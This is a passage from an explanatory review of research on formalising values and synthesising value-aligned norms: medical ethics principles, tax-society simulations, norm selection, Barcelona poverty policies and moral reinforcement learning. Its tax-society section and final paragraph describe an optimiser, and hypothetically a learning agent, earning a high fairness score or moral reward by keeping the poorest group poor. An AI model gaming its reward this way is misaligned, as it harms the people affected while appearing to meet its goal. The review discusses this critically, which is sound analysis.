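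This sum can't work for both principles, because the benefit offsets the harm. Beneficence might count only the +2, and non-maleficence only the −1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave the choice of functions open because settling it through discussion took too long and would have captured the views of only three doctors.

They treat autonomy and justice as duties, which an action can violate whatever its consequences. Taxonomies allow for this because a property can apply to an action as well as a state. For autonomy, the doctors identified three norms: inform patients about a treatment unless they prefer not to know, respect their wishes, and don't coerce or persuade them. The medical team marks each norm as respected (1) or not (0), and one suggestion is to combine the marks in a weighted sum.

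With equal weights, a doctor who informs a patient, pressures her into consenting and then follows her stated wish would score 0.67 for autonomy. If not pressuring patients is a duty, the doctor's other two actions should hardly make up for breaking it. Taking the lowest of the three marks would give 0. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found no clear norms for justice, which concerns people other than the patient. Yet three doctors at the hospital put justice first when Osman and d'Inverno asked them to rank the four principles.

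The user study replaces the long discussions with questionnaires for a larger group of doctors and nurses. Participants label made-up patient cases, and an evolutionary algorithm fits formulas to the labels by repeatedly varying candidate formulas and keeping those that fit best. Other hospitals could repeat the questionnaire, which would let researchers compare what the principles mean in different countries. Because the planned participants are all medical professionals, even the formula for autonomy would reflect their view of it and not the patients'.

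The study has no published results yet. In the December 2025 overview, whose references stop at 2024, Osman describes it as ongoing and does not report the number of participants or any fitted formulas.

### From labelled cases to medical protocols

The formulas are meant to be used in VALAWAI's tools for assessing medical decisions. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols* outlines one such tool, which would connect to Hospital del Mar's Therapeutic Intensity Level system, which helps patients and professionals choose a level of intervention together. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such assessments could also help staff decide when to break a protocol and hospital boards decide when to update one.

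In *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025) propose an algorithm that drafts clinical protocols. For each type of patient, it estimates how well each possible action would align with each principle. It then drops any action if another is at least as good on every principle and better on at least one. If surgery scores 0.8 for beneficence and −0.4 for non-maleficence, palliative care scores 0.3 and 0.5, and waiting scores 0.1 and 0.2, the algorithm drops waiting because palliative care scores higher on both. A clinician then chooses between surgery and palliative care, and the protocol makes that choice obligatory for patients of that type.

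This procedure avoids ranking the principles, in keeping with the ethical theory they come from. But it doesn't guarantee that the resulting protocol is aligned with all four principles, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude it does by construction. An action that scores 0.9 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy is kept as long as no other action scores as high for beneficence. The clinician can reject it, but then protecting autonomy depends on the clinician's judgement. The paper presents the method without results, and leaves tests on Hospital del Mar's protocols to future work.

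### Learning values from comparisons and behaviour

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, at the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid, learn both the meanings of values and their weights. For the meanings, experts compare two courses of action on one value at a time and indicate how much better one is. A neural network then learns to score individual actions so that the totals reproduce these comparisons. For the weights, they use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the priorities under which an agent's observed behaviour would be the best choice. The hospital study aims for a formula that a doctor could read and dispute, which is harder to do with a neural network.

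In their introductory example, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the slower motorway. They warn that such results depend on the units. Measuring time in units half as long would double the efficiency scores, and the driver would then take the city route, with a total of −9.2 against −9.6 for the motorway.

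They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among five actions, such as evacuating people or preparing equipment. The firefighter balances professionalism against proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible. The learned meanings ranked about 99 per cent of random pairs of action sequences correctly, and the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones.

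The second simulation uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned the meanings of these values almost perfectly but got some of the weights wrong. For a driver whose weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67 respectively, it found 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so whether she cares about efficiency or sustainability can't be inferred from her routes. The learned weights still ranked 95 per cent of route pairs correctly, which is good enough for predicting her choices but not for a value-aware system, which would tell her that sustainability partly explains her route when she is indifferent to it.

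Both tests were also easier than learning from people. The simulated agents decide by a weighted sum, which is the form the method learns, and the method used their exact decision rules instead of a sample of their trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say their main next step is to use real-world data. They have tried a similar method on a real dataset, but only for one-off decisions.

The method also assumes that everyone in a society means roughly the same thing by each value and that only the weights differ. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, and cite the example of uHelp, where fairness can mean either give and take or an even workload. Applied to both uHelp communities at once, the method would search for a single meaning of fairness, and no choice of weights could turn one reading into the other. The researchers suggest combining their approach with Osman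 and d'Inverno's taxonomies, and letting the weights change with context, so that a driver who usually favours efficiency could switch to sustainability in densely populated areas.

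## Choosing norms by the values they promote

Once somebody has written a formula for a value, a computer can use it to search for new norms as well as to score proposed ones. Montes and Sierra set out a method for this in their 2022 paper. The designer chooses the kinds of norms but leaves their numbers open, such as the rate of a tax or the size of a fine. For each value *v*, the designer also writes a function *f*<sub>*v*</sub> that grades any state of the world from −1, if the state strongly opposes the value, to 1, if it strongly promotes it. The alignment of a normative system *N* is the expected grade of the final state:

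Algn(*N*, *v*) = E[*f*<sub>*v*</sub>(final state under *N*)]

To estimate this score, a program simulates the society many times with the norms in force, grades the final state of each run and averages the grades. The first IIIA model instead averaged over every step of a path. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, explain that the newer score depends on how good things are at the end, regardless of how the society got there.

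### The tax society

Montes and Sierra's example is a society of 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade their taxes. Each agent starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100. At every step, the agents fall into five groups of 40 by wealth, and four norms apply:

- The first sets a tax rate for each group, as a fraction of its members' wealth.
- The second sets the share of the tax fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5 per cent.
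- The third sets the chance of catching an evader, which can't exceed 50 per cent.
- The fourth sets the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

A state's grade for equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index. Fairness here means that evaders should suffer for evading, and its grade is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group. Montes and Sierra grade a state on both values together by multiplying the two grades, and they make the product negative if both grades are negative.

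A normative system in this society consists of twelve numbers. Montes and Sierra search for good ones with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 100 candidates, scores them, and combines the better ones into new candidates. Each score comes from 500 simulated paths of ten steps. The search can stop as soon as a candidate scores above 0.9, so the "optimal" systems are the best it found and may not be the best possible.

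| Norms | Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest (%) | Chance of capture; fine (%) | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting state) | – | – | – | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Best for equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44; 61 | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Best for fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45; 56 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
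| Best for the combination | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31; 77 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Best compromise | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45; 85 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The norms that score highest on equality let most evaders become the richest agents in the society. This barely affects the Gini index because there are so few evaders. If the ten evaders each had one and a half times the average wealth and the other 190 agents had equal wealth, the index would be 0.025, which gives a score of 0.95.

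The norms that do best on fairness take about two thirds of the wealth of the two richest groups, where undetected evaders tend to end up, and pay most of the fund to the middle groups. The poorest group gets only 2 per cent of the fund, so evaders who have fallen into it can't leave it. But at least 30 of that group's 40 members are law-abiding, since there are only ten evaders. Montes and Sierra report that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

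The search worked as intended in both cases. The fairness formula counts only the evaders at the bottom, so keeping the whole bottom group poor is an effective way to raise the score, though few people would call it fair. An optimiser can use any route to a high score that the formula allows, including those the designer would have ruled out if she had thought of them. A formula that is good enough for comparing two proposals may therefore be a poor target for a search.

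Including the second value in the target helps, but the formula that combines the two values can give a lower score even when both improve. Compared with the starting state, the equality norms raise equality from 0.34 to 0.95 and fairness from −0.59 to −0.28, yet the combined score falls from −0.22 to −0.26. This happens because the formula multiplies the two grades, so when fairness is negative, a larger equality grade makes the product more negative.

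### Which norm does the work

Montes and Sierra expect designers to inspect the results, revise their choices and search again. One of their tools for this is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. A norm's Shapley value is the alignment gained by adding it to the norms already in place, averaged over every order in which the norms could be added.

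Suppose that detecting evaders raises a score by 0.2 on its own, while fines alone do nothing because nobody is caught. Together they raise the score by 0.8. If detection comes first, it adds 0.2 and fines add 0.6. If fines come first, they add nothing and detection adds 0.8. Averaged over the two orders, detection adds 0.5 and fines add 0.3, which sum to the full 0.8.

In the tax society, a norm counts as absent when its numbers are set to a baseline of no taxes, equal shares of the fund, no detection and no fines. For the equality norms, the Shapley values are 0.50 for the taxes, 0.03 for the shares, 0.07 for detection and 0.01 for the fine. They sum to 0.61, the difference between the final score of 0.95 and the starting score of 0.34. The fairness values (0.19, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.42) also sum to the difference in scores, 1.52. For the combination, the published values of 0.00, 0.27, 0.25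 and 0.31 sum to 0.83, but the scores differ by 0.88. Rounding can't explain a gap of 0.05, so the list probably contains a misprint.

Montes and Sierra infer from the equality values that wealth evens out as soon as the government collects the taxes, and that the rule for sharing out the fund hardly matters. But the baseline already gives every group an equal share, so removing the sharing rule replaces it with a very similar one. The 0.50 is therefore the credit for taxes and equal sharing together. A flat tax alone leaves the Gini index unchanged, as the one-third tax did in the prisoner's dilemma. If the government returns the proceeds of a flat 27 per cent tax in equal amounts, the wealth gap between any two taxpayers shrinks by 27 per cent per step, and about 4 per cent of it remains after ten steps.

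The fairness values are more informative. The sharing rule, which affects everybody, gets as much credit as detection and fines, which affect only evaders.

### Looking for a compromise

The second tool measures how compatible values are under a given set of norms. Values are compatible to degree *d* if the norms' alignment with each of them is at least *d*. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree −0.28 under the equality norms, 0.60 under the fairness norms and 0.71 under the norms for the combination of the two.

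A designer can also search for the highest degree directly by having the algorithm maximise the lower of the two scores. The best compromise it found scores 0.74 on both values. Under this compromise, the society splits into two clusters, one above and one below 50 units of wealth, with all the evaders in the lower one. Montes and Sierra concede that one could see this as little improvement on 0.71, and the norms for the combination score much higher on fairness.

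The compromise has the highest fine of the four systems but only the third-highest fairness score, so heavier fines are not the main reason evaders end up at the bottom. Balancing two formulas also does not fix the flaws in either, since the poorest group still gets only 3 per cent of the fund.

### Selecting norms from a list

Another group of researchers, several of them also at IIIA, start from finished norms and select a consistent subset. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) ask the decision-maker to state how strongly each norm supports each value, from −1 to 1, and which values matter more. A program then looks for the set with the highest total support in which no norms conflict or make each other redundant. It can also account for costs and a budget.

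The method scales well to large sets of norms. Even in the hardest tests, the solver needed about seven seconds for 1,000 norms and less than five minutes for 5,000. Serramia and colleagues suggest using the method for public consultations such as France's Parlement et Citoyens, where eleven consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017.

But adding up support can contradict the society's ranking of values. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) shows this with the example of an airport border. One norm lets everyone cross freely, which supports free movement. It is incompatible with three norms that support safety by requiring travellers to show a passport, pass a security check and fill in a customs form. If the society prefers free movement to safety, the 2018 method gives free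 movement a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1. Together, the three safety norms still outweigh the free-movement norm by 3 to 2.

The 2020 method needs only a ranking of the values and a list of which norms promote which. It prefers the set with more norms for the top value, and uses lower values only to break ties. In the airport example, which has six safety norms, this amounts to giving the free-movement norm 7 points and each safety norm 1, so free movement always wins. The drawback is that a norm that helped free movement only slightly would also outweigh any number of safety checks. If the two values rank equally, the method counts norms, so the more numerous safety norms win.

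Montes and Sierra make a more basic objection: the support of each norm for each value enters the calculation "without further justification". They argue that whether a norm supports a value has to be determined from the norm's outcomes. A decision-maker might reasonably assume that heavier fines support fairness, and a selection method would use that assumption without testing it, but the simulation of the tax society shows that other norms can matter just as much.

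### Deriving support from judgements of actions

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, offer what amounts to an answer, in work that VALAWAI helped to fund. They derive a norm's support for a value from moral judgements of the action that the norm regulates. Each value gives an action two numbers from −1 to 1: α<sup>+</sup> for how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and α<sup>−</sup> for how praiseworthy it is to skip it. The two can't have the same sign. An obligation to perform the action then supports the value to the degree

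(α<sup>+</sup> − α<sup>−</sup>) ÷ 2

A prohibition gets an obligation's number with the sign reversed. A permission gets an obligation's number multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that the decision-maker chooses.

In their example, agents come across rubbish on their way somewhere. Clearing rubbish that blocks the path gets 0.8 for civility and skipping it gets 0, so an obligation to clear it supports civility to the degree 0.4. With civility weighted twice as heavily as timeliness, and a factor of 1 for permissions, the candidate norms score as follows:

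| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clear rubbish in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clear all rubbish they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The method therefore selects the first norm. Somebody still has to supply the 0.8, which remains unexplained but now applies to the action instead of the norm. That is some progress, because large surveys already ask people what they think of actions. But it doesn't meet the demand for evidence about outcomes, because the score would stay the same even if an obligation to clear rubbish led people to drop more of it.

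Serramia and colleagues try the method on 2017 survey data from the European Values Study. They consider whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit adoption by same-sex couples, and divorce when it is justified. They use the average answer of religious respondents as the judgement of the value "religion", and the average answer of the others as the judgement of "permissiveness". Each value's weight is its group's share of respondents. For adoption in Sweden, this gives 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 ≈ 0.56 in favour of permission. The Czech score is 0.07, and Albania's is −0.62. The method selects norms that permit both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibit both in Albania.

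With these inputs, the values do not affect the result, because weighting each group's average answer by the group's size gives the average answer of all respondents. The method therefore recommends whatever the average respondent approves of, and a minority has no protection if the majority disapproves of it. Serramia and colleagues present the case as an illustration and name the method's utilitarian character as a limitation.

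### Policies towards the poor in Barcelona

In *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) judge real policies by their simulated outcomes. They ask whether laws that express aporophobia, the philosopher Adela Cortina's term for rejection and fear of the poor, increase inequality.

The simulated citizens have profiles based on demographic data from Barcelona and live on a 10-by-10 grid with homes, workplaces and other facilities. Unlike the agents in the tax society, they choose what to do. They have needs such as food, shelter and friendship, and the satisfaction of each need declines over time. At every step, an agent scores each available action. For each need, it multiplies the amount the action would satisfy that need by the need's urgency (1 minus its current satisfaction level) and by the importance of that category of needs. It then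 adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose an agent's food level is 0.2 and her friendship level is 0.6, and she gives basic needs an importance of 1 and belonging an importance of 0.5. If shopping fully satisfies the need for food, it scores 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. An evening with friends that fully satisfies the need for friendship scores 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. She goes shopping, and her food level rises by 0.5. But she can't shop if she can't afford the food, so policies that change her wealth also change what she can do.

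Aguilera and colleagues labelled each policy as discriminatory or non-discriminatory, with help from specialised NGOs. The non-discriminatory policies include 700 a month for unemployed people who have paid contributions, a minimum income of 735 a month for people with no wealth, and housing for the homeless. The discriminatory ones include a fine for sleeping on the street or committing a minor crime. The discriminatory policies led to greater wealth inequality than the others.

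This result is not very surprising, because policies that give money to the poorest people tend to reduce inequality and policies that fine them tend to increase it, whatever the attitude behind them. Isolating the effect of discrimination would require comparing policies that transfer similar amounts but treat the poor differently. Aguilera and colleagues also acknowledge that wealth inequality isn't the same as poverty, and call the study a proof of concept. *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (2023) describes the model's architecture and includes plans to extend the work to Johannesburg and New York.

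### Several values and several voters

Montes and Sierra have to reduce their values to one number before they can search. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, avoid this in an adapted version of the tax society. Their algorithms discard solutions by the same rule as the algorithm for clinical protocols, and the agents then vote on the rest. One of the winning solutions scores 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, both above the compromise's 0.74. But the two results aren't comparable, because under the winning solution's norms the catch rate for evaders is 92 per cent, despite a stated cap of 50 per cent, and the groups' shares of the fund add up to 276 per cent.

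In a second test, the government and four of the five wealth groups each have their own value. The poorest group wants a low tax rate, yet the winning solution taxes it at 71 per cent, the highest rate. The voting rule may explain this. Each citizen picks a norm at random and votes for the solution that sets it highest, so a poor citizen who picks her tax rate votes for the solution that taxes her most.

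Agents can negotiate instead of voting. Osman reports an IIIA method for automated negotiation that accounts for social values such as fairness as well as each agent's own gain.

### Rewards for learning agents

A designer who controls how an agent learns can adjust its rewards as well as the norms around it. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents theory and algorithms for creating an environment in which an agent learns to respect several moral values while pursuing its own objective.

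The designer has to decide how much weight to give the moral rewards. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the group's approach, in which the moral part of the reward penalises violations of moral requirements and rewards praiseworthy actions. An algorithm then finds the smallest weight for this part that guarantees that the agent's best policy is also the morally best one. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for arriving early by kicking rubbish aside, and 7 points plus one moral point for stopping to clear it. Clearing the rubbish is the better choice if the moral weight is above 3.

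The guarantee in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez Soto, Serramià Amorós and colleagues, 2022) applies only when value-aligned behaviour is possible. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir prove that current formal models of value alignment are compatible with this kind of learning, which suggests that the scores for norms could also serve as rewards.

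In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) observe that the turn to reinforcement learning has sidelined philosophy, and they look for clearer criteria for when a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour counts as moral. A guarantee about rewards can't supply those criteria, because it covers only the designer's formula. For example, an agent that set taxes and learned from the tax society's fairness formula could earn a high moral reward by keeping the poorest fifth of the population poor.
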